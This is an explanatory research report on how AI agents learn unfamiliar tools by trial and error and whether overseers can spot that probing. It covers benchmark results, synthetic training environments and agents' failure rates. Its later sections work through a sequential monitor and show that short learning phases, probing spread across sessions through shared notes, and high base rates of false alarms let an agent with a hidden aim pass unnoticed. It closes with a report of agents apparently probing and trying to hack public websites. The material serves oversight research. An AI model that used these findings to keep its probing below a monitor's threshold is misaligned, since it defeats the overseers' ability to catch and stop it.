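The harness affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. In the provider's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every reasoning-effort setting, including "none". In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. On the games it solved in both, Astra was about 3.7 times faster in the provider's harness and used 49 per cent fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These figures are consistent with Astra having less to work out again, but ARC Prize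 did not count repeated probes separately, and better planning may account for some of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol had shown the same effect in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept its reasoning and summarised older context. In cd82, the painting game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings Sol solved all six levels, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

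François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair because any customer could use them and OpenAI hadn't designed them for the benchmark. This also makes them relevant to overseers. A company that measured an agent's learning under one harness could greatly overestimate how many trials it would need after a routine change of settings.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, went further by having the agent write down what it learns as a computer program. The program predicts the result of each action, and the agent improves it in a cycle:

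1. The agent writes or revises the program to express its current theory of the environment.
2. The harness runs the program against every action recorded so far and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The agent searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that should reach its goal. This search uses no actions in the real environment.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first result that differs from the prediction.

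Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent on the 25 public games with Claude Code, which already let the model keep notes and run code, and 99.2 per cent with Schema. With Schema, it used 57 per cent as many actions as the human baseline across all 183 levels.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with the whole system, 58.8 per cent when it wrote its theory in prose, and 52.4 per cent when nothing stopped a plan after a wrong prediction. In that last version, it spent 58 per cent of its actions on plans that had already gone wrong. On one level of cn04, the agent needed 279 actions with a program and 1,219 with prose notes.

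The near-perfect score should be discounted somewhat. The public games are easier than the private ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns against using public scores to measure progress, since developers can adapt their systems to games they have seen. But Schema also helped in DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules in which players lose lives for wrong answers. Across 21 games at medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 and lost 96 lives in a basic harness, and won 19 and lost 34 lives with Schema.

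### Tools with missing or misleading instructions

Ordinary tools differ from these games. OpaqueToolsBench, by Hallinan and colleagues, has one environment that tests agents on tools with missing documentation and two that test them on tools whose behaviour is too complicated to document.

To test the effect of missing documentation, the researchers took 150 simple tasks, such as fetching the weather or calculating the area of a polygon, and gave the agent a few functions for each. They replaced the functions' names with meaningless ones and removed some or all of the descriptions. The agent attempted each task, and an editing model then used the record of the attempt to rewrite the functions' descriptions. They repeated this until the descriptions stopped changing.

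GPT-5 needed few rounds. When it started with only meaningless names, it took an average of 3.44 rounds and succeeded on 80 per cent of tasks. In another version, it had a description of each function but no information about the arguments, and at first it failed every task because it kept calling the functions without any. After an average of 2.66 rounds, it succeeded on 86 per cent, compared with 95 per cent when it had complete documentation. A round is an attempt at the whole task and may contain several calls, so these figures somewhat understate the number of probes.

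Testing every tool separately beforehand was a worse method. An earlier system that worked this way used 3.5 to 7.5 times as many tokens, partly because it explored many tools that a task didn't need. When given only meaningless tool names, it reached 44 per cent.

In the chess environment, even thousands of trials were not enough. At each turn, the agent chose one of several chess programs to make the move. In one version, each of four programs played strongly in one phase of the game and made random legal moves in the others. The agent practised from 200 positions, playing ten moves from each, for up to three rounds. GPT-5's share of correct choices rose from 23.5 to 40.1 per cent, well below the 64.4 per cent it reached with accurate descriptions. The new description of the opening specialist recommended it especially for endgames, where it moved at random.

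In another version, the agent had to recognise the strongest of three programs. After practice, GPT-5 chose it 29.1 per cent of the time, less often than chance, though its playing strength improved. The strongest program is hard to identify because a position after ten moves reflects every choice the agent made and the opponent's replies. The agent therefore gets many results, but each is weak evidence about any one tool.

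Experience with search tools gave mixed results. With nine tools that each covered a different subject, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 18.1 to 21.9 per cent, close to the 22.5 per cent it reached with accurate descriptions. When the agent also had a general search tool, experience raised accuracy only from 21.8 to 22.1 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent with accurate descriptions. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models would probably do better in all three environments. Tools that give noisy results should still be harder to learn than tools that give clear ones, because that difference comes from the tools.

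Agents also waste trials by not using what they find. In three sets of tasks, Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In the command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80 per cent of runs but used it in 37 to 50 per cent. In the software repair tasks, they found it in at least half of runs but used it in 6 to 17 per cent.

It now looks less likely that the agents left the solution alone to avoid cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another model to examine the agents' reasoning in the runs where they found the solution but didn't use it. They found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a possible trap, and most of the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. An agent's written reasoning may not include every motive, but inattention fits this evidence better.

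Agents used the planted solution more often when they reasoned for longer. On the command-line tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used it in 11 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest. When agents also had a dedicated file-editing program, they were less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing out of habit. All the models in this study were weaker than Astra, so Astra may overlook such solutions much less often.

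### Which interfaces take few trials

ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of conditions. A game offers at most seven kinds of action, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize itself says the benchmark does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In the records system, a command may take several arguments, other employees change the data while the agent works, and the task "correct the addresses" may have no obvious end.

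Many software tools nevertheless have the features that make trials informative. A file system, a database or a web service usually responds at once, does the same thing each time, and returns a readable error when something is wrong. Evidence from ARC-AGI-3 and the simple functions in OpaqueToolsBench suggests that a capable agent can learn the part of such an interface it needs in a few to a few dozen probes. At one probe every fifteen seconds, the faster pace in the earlier example, ten probes take two and a half minutes and leave little for an overseer to notice.

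The agent needs more trials when results are noisy, and better reasoning can only partly offset this. Suppose the agent miscopies one supplier number in fifty and wants to discover this from its own use of the system. The chance of at least one mistake in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, so it needs 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The agent could instead check every number it copies, which would make its exact error rate less important.

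Exploring a large environment also takes many actions, even when each rule is easy to learn. MazeBench, another test that Zeng and colleagues used, has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. With Schema, GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions over 36 hours, slightly more than the median of 29 for the 50 best human players. By about action 2,600, it had learned how sliding on ice works. About 25,000 actions later, it used that rule to plan a 38-action route in a room it hadn't seen before, and every action went as predicted. An agent that needed only the gem in that room could have skipped most of the exploration.

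An agent may need only a few trials to learn some interfaces, but each trial can be slow. A manager may take a day to answer a request for approval, and asking her a hundred times to learn how she decides would change how she responds. To learn by trial what "close" does to a record, the agent would need only one dummy record, but it would have to wait ninety days to see the record deleted.

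## What training and documentation supply in advance

Much of an agent's trial and error can happen before deployment, because developers have models practice extensively on real or simulated tools during training. An agent that has practiced on similar interfaces may need only a few trials on a new one, and good documentation can reduce that number further.

### How an agent practises on tools

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, built 1,000 small applications for agents to practise on, in areas such as shopping, travel and finance. A language model wrote them, starting from little more than a list of 100 popular websites, at a cost of about $57 per hundred applications. Each has a database, about 35 tools and ten tasks. Training repeats four steps:

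1. The training software picks a task, such as changing the delivery date of an order, and starts 16 fresh copies of the application.
2. The agent attempts the task separately in each copy, calling tools and reading the results for up to 20 turns.
3. A program compares the database before and after each attempt, and a language model uses the comparison to score the attempt. Success scores 1, partial success 0.1 and failure 0. A wrongly formatted tool call ends the attempt and scores −1.
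4. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that actions from the better attempts become more likely and actions from the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the other 15:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the agent learns nothing from the task. Training changes the agent's weights, so what it learns this way lasts after the run, unlike what it learns through in-context adaptation.

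These applications are ordinary programs, so an order the agent cancels stays cancelled. Other developers skip the programming and have a second language model make up each tool's reply. *ToolSpace* (2026) describes this method as cheap to scale but prone to invented facts and inconsistent states. Building working applications has become largely automatic. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes software that turns the name of an activity, such as flight booking, into a working practice environment.

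This kind of practice is now standard. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports for several leading models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, show that synthetic data is central to their training as agents.

### Transfer to unfamiliar tools

Practice in training weakens the case for a visible learning period only if it helps the agent use tools it has not practised on. Wang and colleagues trained models on 526 of their applications and tested them on three benchmarks made by other people, one of which used live online services.

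*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) used fewer applications but far more tasks, with 64 apps, 10,472 tools and 458,752 tasks. The researchers also used a different training method, in which a large model, GLM-5.2, made up to four attempts at each task and smaller models were trained to imitate its first success.

| Study | Weights in the model | Test | Success before | Success after |
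|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion | Choosing and calling functions | 53.8% | 65.9% |
| | 8 billion | Customer-service conversations | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| | 8 billion | Live online services | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Szot and colleagues | 9 billion | AppWorld, harder set | 26.4% | 77.0% |
| | 9 billion | Four new apps from the same generator | 1.5% | 64.0% |
| | 27 billion | AppWorld, harder set | 61.5% | 81.5% |
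| | 27 billion | Four new apps from the same generator | 20.0% | 69.8% |

AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with 457 tools, is the better test of transfer in the second study, because the study's four new apps came from the same generator as the practice apps and probably resemble them in many ways. The gain on AppWorld is still large. Both studies used small models. Larger models start from a higher level, so they have less to gain.

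Variety mattered more than repetition. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on only ten applications, it became much worse at the outside tests, probably because it had learned the peculiarities of those ten. It improved with 100 applications and further with 526. Szot and colleagues found that extra tasks in the same few apps helped at first, but that beyond a few thousand tasks, adding apps helped more. An agent that has practised on one records system can memorise that "close" hides a record, but an agent that has practised on a hundred systems where "close" means different things does better to check what it means in each new one.

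The gains were smallest on long tasks. In the function-calling test, the model Wang and colleagues trained improved by 26.7 percentage points on the simplest tasks and by 1.1 points on the hardest. Success rates also don't show how many probes an agent made.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, come closer to counting the trials that simulation can replace. Their system, DreamGym, uses a language model to predict how a website or other environment would respond. In a simulated online shop, a model succeeded on 65.0 per cent of tasks after practising for 80,000 steps in the shop itself, and on 63.9 per cent after practising only on DreamGym's predictions. When it practised on the predictions and then for 5,000 steps in the shop, one sixteenth as many, it succeeded on 75.0 per cent.

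But DreamGym learned these predictions from records of other agents using these environments, so the agent needed no trials of its own only because others had already made some. On WebArena, a harder test with realistic websites, DreamGym roughly doubled the success rate, but only to between 9 and 14.5 per cent. Skills carried over between the shop and the websites, but performance dropped sharply when the researchers moved the agents to household chores in a simulated building.

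If practice covers a type of task densely enough, an agent may hardly need to adapt. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened to the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use static puzzles with coloured grids. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. A supposedly new puzzle will then closely resemble some the model has practised.

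The paper's evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's number code for colours although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on such puzzles, but it is weaker evidence that training had replaced adaptation. Still, such training would work for any interface that a developer can generate in many versions and check automatically, including databases, file systems and mail programs.

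### What an agent learns from its own attempts

Practice also corrects the error in the prize and frog example, where a model treats its own choice as if a knowledgeable expert had made it. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten were the same in every game, while those of the last five changed at random. A small model learned from records of experts who knew the whole code and never set a switch wrongly. It could learn the ten fixed settings, but it also learned to expect that any settings it chose for the other five would open the lock.

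The researchers then let the model play, labelled its failed games as failures and trained it on the results. The distance between its predictions of success and the true chances, which would be zero for a perfect match, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But the share of locks it opened rose only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

Retraining had removed most of the false confidence but had not supplied the missing code. Five switches have 32 possible settings, so a player who flips one switch at a time may need 31 flips to try them all. Earlier practice cannot shorten that search, because the code is new in every game. An agent with less false confidence also has more reason to keep trying, so this kind of training could make its probes more numerous and easier to see.

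The same paper describes a related error about the agent's own future actions. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond. A model that imitates the winners among them therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would follow a diamond with two more. If it trains repeatedly on its own winning games, that share rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

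Douglas and colleagues found a similar improvement in noughts and crosses. Two rounds of training on the model's own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. These are early results from very small models, and the researchers left full-scale language models for later work. But they suggest that an agent can learn what it can carry out before deployment.

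Training on tasks can also make an agent explore less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text-based worlds without a task and asked them to discover as much as they could in 100 steps. They scored each agent by the percentage it found of a fixed list of places, objects and possible actions. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 28.5 per cent before training that rewarded only finished tasks and 18.8 per cent after it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.5 per cent, so not all language models explore poorly.

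Ye and colleagues then rewarded exploration directly. For every five practice attempts at a task, the agent made one attempt scored only on how much it discovered. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 73.9 per cent of tasks with ordinary training, 77.2 per cent with this training, and 79.5 per cent when it could also explore before starting. In its failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4 to 24.9 per cent, and the rate at which it recovered from errors rose from zero to 20.1 per cent.

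The amount of probing an overseer sees therefore depends partly on what the developer rewarded. An agent trained only to finish tasks may skip exploration and make errors, as overconfident agents do when they run a command without testing it. If the agent was trained to explore, it will do so at the start of every job, including harmless ones.

### Manuals, source code and notes

Reading can replace many trials. For example, an agent that can open the records system's source code may learn from a single line that closed records disappear after ninety days, instead of waiting to see one disappear.

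Developers train agents to look up their tools in documentation. In the apps that Szot and colleagues built, an agent starts without a description of every tool and finds what it needs with commands that list the apps, list the tools in one app and open a tool's documentation. A model trained on successful attempts at such tasks learns to look things up as a normal first step. These lookups produce no errors in a company's logs and look like ordinary careful work.

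Instructions still help some agents more than others. In *KISS* (2026), researchers gave ten coding agents the same hand-built package of knowledge about scientific software and asked them to simulate river flow in China. The work had 14 stages, and the agents made 3,000 attempts in total. The best agent completed 84 per cent and the worst 33 per cent. Timeouts and lost connections caused some of this difference, so it does not only reflect how well the agents used the package.

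Notes from earlier sessions can also save trials, and they mean that the probing happens in a different session from the action that depends on it. Ye and colleagues had one agent explore a text-based world and write notes, then gave Qwen3-4B the notes and a task. Notes by Claude Opus 4.5 raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, and notes by GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0. Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2 points. In a further test, notes written after only ten steps also hurt performance. Poor notes can therefore be worse than none, but an agent can benefit from a more capable agent's probing.

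Suppose an agent in the records system discovers by probing in March that its account can search only by supplier number and that any batch of more than twenty changes goes to a manager. It saves both facts in a shared file. In May another agent reads the file, searches by number and submits its changes in batches of twenty. Someone who recognised the probing in March would have had two months of warning. A reviewer who looks only at the May run will see that the agent opened the file but will find no probing.

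### A new mail system

Suppose a developer has trained an agent on several hundred simulated mail systems with different commands, limits and rules. A company connects it to a mail system it has never used and asks it to send a reminder to every customer with an unpaid invoice. The agent brings several habits from its practice:

- It searches for a message to get its identifier before trying to open or answer it.
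- It asks for the next page when a search returns only the first fifty results.
- It treats a draft as unsent until the system confirms otherwise.
- It checks whether deletion is permanent, because the practice systems differed on this.
- It waits and tries again after an error that reports too many requests.

An agent without this practice might have to learn each of these by trial. The trained agent lacks only facts about this company and its system.

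| Local fact | How the agent can learn it | What the log would hold |
|---|---|---|
| How to write a date in a search | Read the tool's description | A documentation lookup |
| Which shared mailbox it may use | Open the account settings | A settings lookup |
| The largest attachment allowed | Read the limit, or exceed it once | A lookup or one error |
| Which of two customers called Meyer owes money | Search old messages | Ordinary searches |
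| Whether outgoing mail waits for approval | Send the first reminder and check | One reminder and one lookup |
| Whether the sales manager objects to the wording | Ask her, or wait for a complaint | A message and, hours later, a reply |

The agent can learn the first five facts in about ten calls, which take a few minutes at most; only the manager's opinion takes hours to learn. The only likely error in those calls concerns an attachment. The first reminder is both a probe and part of the assigned work, so an overseer would have no reason to single it out.

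### Whether rehearsal only moves the trials

The trials have still taken place during training, arguably under better conditions for oversight. The developer controls the practice environments, can record everything in them and can examine the records for as long as it likes before releasing the agent. In the training that Wang and colleagues describe, each update used 1,024 attempts of up to 20 turns, and there were up to 96 updates, which makes nearly two million turns at most, all on the researchers' own computers.

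But trial and error is what training is meant to produce. Since a task teaches nothing when all 16 attempts succeed, developers look for tasks that the agent often fails. DreamGym measures the value of a task by how much its results vary:

value = average of (result − average result)²,

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the agent succeeds half the time, the value is 0.25, the highest possible. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the value is 0.09. The system then generates more tasks like the most valuable ones. Failed calls and changes of approach fill the records by design, and a developer who treated them as a warning would have to stop every training run.

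The records also don't show what the agent will later use its skills for. Finding the right mailbox and checking that a message has gone out take the same skills whether the message is a reminder or a scam. Overseers might notice an agent that did something forbidden during training, but practising with a mail system is not forbidden.

Some deployed agents have made no trials of their own. Szot and colleagues trained models on GLM-5.2's successful attempts and discarded its failed ones. Anyone looking for the trial and error behind such a model would have to examine the records of the model it learned from.

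Training records could also show overseers which kinds of interface an agent has practiced on. A developer could set aside some practice applications, as Szot and colleagues did, and count how many calls the trained agent needs to master each one. This would give an estimate, before deployment, of how long the agent will take to learn an interface, but only for similar interfaces. Companies that buy an agent usually can't make this estimate. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* notes that the developers of the leading models it surveys have neither released their synthetic training data nor described in detail how they made it.

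### What a simulator cannot teach

A generated application contains only what its maker or the model that wrote it put there. An agent could practise on a thousand invented records systems without encountering the ninety-day rule, because that rule exists only in one company's software. A developer with a copy of the real system could include the rule, but would have to update the copy whenever the company changed its settings.

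Some omissions are deliberate. Wang and colleagues start every task after login and leave out access control, reasoning that a person usually handles it. Their agents therefore get no practice at finding out what an account is allowed to do, which is often one of the first things an agent must learn in a real company. Szot and colleagues leave out users who answer questions, and say their generated data lack the depth of long email chains and notes.

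Practice can also teach an agent the wrong things. When Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their applications, the models reported faults in 74 and 83 per cent of them. Most of the faults probably affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, since about 4 per cent of training attempts ran into an error in the environment. After training, the 8-billion-weight model also did somewhat worse on a test of whether models avoid making up tool calls. The researchers think this is because their scoring always encouraged tool use and penalised refusals. In deployment, an agent that has learned to favour tool use may call a tool when it should stop and ask, which could leave an error for an overseer to find.

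Simulated people are the weakest substitute. In *K2-Horizon*, a language model plays the user. In its own context, it has the assistant role and the agent's replies appear as user messages. It never sees the agent's tool calls. This kind of practice can teach an agent to ask for a missing invoice number, but not how a particular sales manager will react to fifty reminders sent in her name.

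## Whether trials stand out from ordinary work

An agent that has practised on hundreds of simulated systems still makes a few probes when it meets a new one, and the software that runs it can log every call. Overseers get a warning from these probes only if they can tell them apart from agents' routine calls. The difficulty depends on the kind of probe, how often harmless agents make the same kind, and how many sessions the overseers have to watch.

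### Three kinds of probe

A standard measure of how much a sign reveals is the likelihood ratio. For a call in an agent's log, it is

likelihood ratio = P(call | session of concern) / P(call | ordinary session),

where a session of concern is one in which the agent has an aim that overseers would want to stop. A ratio of 1 means that the call reveals nothing about the agent's aim. A ratio of 3 means that it triples the odds that the session is of concern.

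Probes differ greatly on this measure. The examples in the table, from the records system, are invented.

| Kind of probe | Example | Ordinary reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| First use of a granted tool | The agent runs "link" for the first time | Every agent has to start somewhere |
| Unexplained test | Asked only to look up one supplier, the agent changes a dummy record and changes it back | Caution, or a misread task |
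| Unpermitted call | The agent tries to open the payroll database, which is closed to its account | A wrong guess about its permissions, or a task it can't finish otherwise |

The likelihood ratio for an agent's first use of a tool is close to 1, because every agent has to use a tool for the first time, whether or not it has a harmful aim. If the company starts 500 agents on a Monday, the log will contain 500 first uses of "find" by the evening. The overseer can tell from these entries how far each agent has got in learning its tools, but almost nothing about why it is learning them.

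Tests that the assigned task doesn't explain reveal somewhat more, because an agent with a hidden aim may need to learn things the task doesn't require. An overseer has to know the task to recognise such a test, so if the log records the agent's tool calls but not its instructions, every test will look unexplained.

An unpermitted call can be strong evidence that a session is of concern, since harmless agents have few reasons to make one. Suppose an agent tries to open payroll in 1 in 1,000 ordinary sessions and 1 in 10 sessions of concern. The likelihood ratio is then 100. The software can also label such calls automatically. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) runs a list of harmless read-only commands without asking, but rejects destructive ones by default and returns a "denied" error. An overseer can search a log for that word without interpreting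 anything.

A denied call may still be an honest mistake. A coding agent might try to delete a folder of temporary files to tidy up, without knowing that the harness forbids the command. A denied call is most informative when someone had already told the agent that the command was forbidden.

### How often ordinary agents fail and explore

Failed calls are the easiest sign of probing to count. In recent tests, roughly 2 to 12 per cent of the calls agents made during ordinary work failed.

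*BankerToolBench* (2026) set agents 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. It counted a call as failed if the output contained an error, and agents recovered from most of these failures within the same run. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), agents explored collections of source code. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 47 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights and shares. It also had three volunteers do the tasks by typing the same tool calls.

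| Source | Who made the calls | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| *BankerToolBench* | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.3% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0% |
| *Agentic Repository Mining* | Three agents | 1.7–2.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 6.2% |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 7.5% |
| | Qwen3-Max | 10.1% |
| | People | 4.8% |

The figures for Li and colleagues are failed calls per task divided by all calls per task. They are somewhat high because the simulated apps sometimes failed at random, to imitate real software. The volunteers failed almost as often as the best model, so in these apps a failure rate of 5 or 6 per cent is not a sign that an agent is confused, let alone dangerous.

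Newer models tend to fail less often. In *BankerToolBench*, the later model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a lower failure rate than the earlier one. Current models, which came out after these tests, probably fail even less. As ordinary failures become rarer, the remaining ones should stand out more, although a capable agent learning its tools for a harmful purpose will also fail less often.

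Even a low failure rate per call means that many sessions contain a failure. If each call has an independent 2.3 per cent chance of failing, a session of 50 calls has a 69 per cent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.977⁵⁰). *StateMirror* (2026) measured the share of sessions directly for a different sort of error, "hallucinated" tool calls, which rest on a false assumption about the environment. At least one appeared in 43.9 per cent of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and in 32.3 per cent of the successful ones. An overseer who investigated every run with such a call would have to investigate almost half of all runs.

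Failure rates depend as much on the type of tool as on the model. In *BankerToolBench*, 11 per cent of terminal commands failed but only 0.3 per cent of file operations did. Many failures come from looking for something that isn't there. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), which tested agents in realistic everyday scenarios, traced 59.5 per cent of failed file calls to a missing file or path. An agent that doesn't know where files are would produce the same error, whatever it needed the file for.

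A change of settings can multiply an agent's failed calls even when the model and the tasks stay the same. In their main test, Li and colleagues gave each model the descriptions of more than 300 tools. When the software showed Gemini 3 Flash only the 30 descriptions that best matched the request, its failed calls rose from 0.68 to 6.45 per task, or about 40 per cent of its calls. An overseer who saw only the logs might have thought the agent had started to test the limits of its interface.

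Failures also come in bursts. One banking agent asked for the same unavailable company filing more than ten times, although the error message included the command that would have helped. Another made over 130 calls in 50 minutes, many of them for companies no longer listed on the stock exchange. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a set of tests with unreliable tools, found that in 48.6 per cent of failed runs the agent kept calling tools intensively after an error without recovering. An overseer could easily mistake such calls for tests that serve no task. Some repetition is deliberate. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that Google's agent-building kit includes an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times.

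Errors don't reliably show whether an agent's work is going well. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared successful and failed tasks in a business system and found similar error rates in both.

Most exploration produces no errors. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest record of everyday agent work, contains almost 18,000 coding sessions and 2 million tool calls from software developers who agreed to share them. The agents typically read and searched before they changed files. The most common specific request, at 18.2 per cent of prompts, was to explain existing code or behaviour, so in those cases the exploration was the task. These developers were early adopters who worked in public, and agents in offices may behave differently.

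Agents explore more when they struggle. In *TensorBench* (2026), a test on a large programming framework, the agents built on OpenAI's Codex models used roughly half their calls to read and search. One of them, Codex 5.3, averaged 25.5 file reads in successful runs and 40.6 in failed ones. More exploration can therefore mean that an agent is working on a hard problem, which is far more common than having a hidden aim.

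### Adding up weak evidence

A single unexplained test call is weak evidence, but an overseer can combine many of them. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, does this efficiently. For each new call, it adds the natural logarithm of the call's likelihood ratio to a running total. Calls that are more common in sessions of concern than in ordinary ones raise the total, and other calls lower it. The test flags the session if the total reaches an upper threshold and clears it if the total falls to a lower one.

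In an invented example, a monitor sorts an agent's calls into "test-like" and "ordinary". Test-like calls make up 10 per cent of normal work and 30 per cent of a phase in which the agent is learning its tools for a harmful purpose. The company accepts false alarms in 0.1 per cent of normal sessions and misses in 1 per cent of learning phases that last long enough for the test to finish.

1. A test-like call adds ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.099 to the total. An ordinary call adds ln(0.70 / 0.90) = −0.251.
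2. The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(0.99 / 0.001) = 6.90. The test clears the session at ln(0.01 / 0.999) = −4.60.
3. During a learning phase, the average change per call is (0.30 × 1.099) − (0.70 × 0.251) = 0.154.
4. The test ends at the upper threshold 99 per cent of the time and at the lower one 1 per cent of the time, so the average final total is (0.99 × 6.90) − (0.01 × 4.60) = 6.78.
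5. Dividing 6.78 by 0.154 gives about 44 calls.

An alarm therefore takes about 44 calls on average. The true average is a few calls higher because the total usually overshoots the threshold slightly.

Now suppose that the learning phase lasts only ten calls, which is plausible now that capable agents can learn many interfaces in a few dozen probes or fewer. Seven test-like calls and three ordinary ones bring the total to (7 × 1.099) − (3 × 0.251) = 6.94, just over the threshold. Six test-like calls are never enough, even in a row, since 6 × 1.099 is only 6.59. The alarm sounds only if at least seven of the ten calls are test-like. When each has a 30 per cent chance of being so, the probability is

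P(7) + P(8) + P(9) + P(10) = 0.0090 + 0.0014 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.011.

The test therefore detects a ten-call learning phase about 1 per cent of the time, although the company designed it to detect 99 per cent. With twenty calls, it would detect about 12 per cent. The 99 per cent figure applies only to an agent that keeps learning until the test has enough evidence.

How much evidence each call provides depends heavily on the share of test-like calls in normal work. The next table changes only that share, keeping the same error rates and 30 per cent test-like calls in the learning phase.

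| Test-like calls in normal work | Average calls before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 12 |
| 10% | About 44 |
| 20% | About 240 |

If 2 per cent of an agent's ordinary calls look like probing, which is close to the failure rates of the best agents in the banking tests, each such call is strong evidence of unusual probing. If the share is 20 per cent, the alarm would usually come far too late. A company with clear documentation and reliable tools would therefore notice unusual probing more easily, because its agents would have fewer ordinary reasons to probe.

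The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the monitor. The first is that the monitor knows both percentages, but nobody has a good sample of agents learning their tools for harmful purposes. The second is that test-like calls occur independently of one another. If they did, normal work would produce seven or more test-like calls in a given set of ten about nine times in a million. But the banking agent that asked for the same filing more than ten times could have triggered the alarm by itself.

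A better monitor would count such a burst as one event, or follow the labelling instructions in *Agent-Editing World Model* and treat repeated failures without a change of approach as noise. Either way, it would need other evidence to reach the threshold.

An unpermitted call with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds ln(100) = 4.6 to the total, as much as four test-like calls. One unpermitted call and three test-like calls would raise the alarm.

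### Why most alarms would be false

Even when a monitor is accurate, nearly all its alarms can be false if concerning sessions are rare. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are concerning. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of concerning sessions and mistakenly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would raise about ten correct alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones.

| | Sessions a day | Alarms a day |
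|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 10 | 9.9 |
| Ordinary | 999,990 | 1,000 |

About 1 per cent of alarms would be real (9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000)), so reviewers would have to check roughly a hundred to find one. At fifteen minutes each, the day's alarms would take about 250 hours to review.

The base rate, ten in a million, affects this result far more than the detection rate does. Perfect detection would raise the number of real alarms from 9.9 to 10 but would not reduce the thousand false ones. Even the payroll sign, with its likelihood ratio of 100, would give almost all false alarms if used alone, because it would appear in about 1,000 ordinary sessions a day and one session of concern.

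The company could require more evidence before raising an alarm. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.001 per cent. In the sequential test, that would raise the upper threshold from 6.90 to 11.50 and the average wait before an alarm from about 44 calls of learning to about 74.

The problems in the two invented examples also compound each other. Suppose the ten sessions of concern each contain only ten calls spent learning, while ordinary sessions run long enough for the test to finish. The monitor would catch about one session of concern every nine days, and reviewers would have to find it among about 9,000 false alarms.

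Real figures could be better or worse, and nobody knows how many agent sessions are of concern. A company that gave its agents very little access could accept a weak monitor. The calculation also counts an alarm as useful only if the agent has a harmful aim. An overseer might want to stop some calls regardless of the agent's aim, and when a call is unpermitted, stopping it can matter more than the aim behind it.

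### Agents that probed public websites

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 2026) reported that agents with ordinary tasks had done something that most overseers would want to stop. Working with the independent research lab Transluce, the researchers examined tens of thousands of public records, apparently from AI agents, on a web security service. The clearest early case dated from 6 March, and weaker evidence went back to November 2025.

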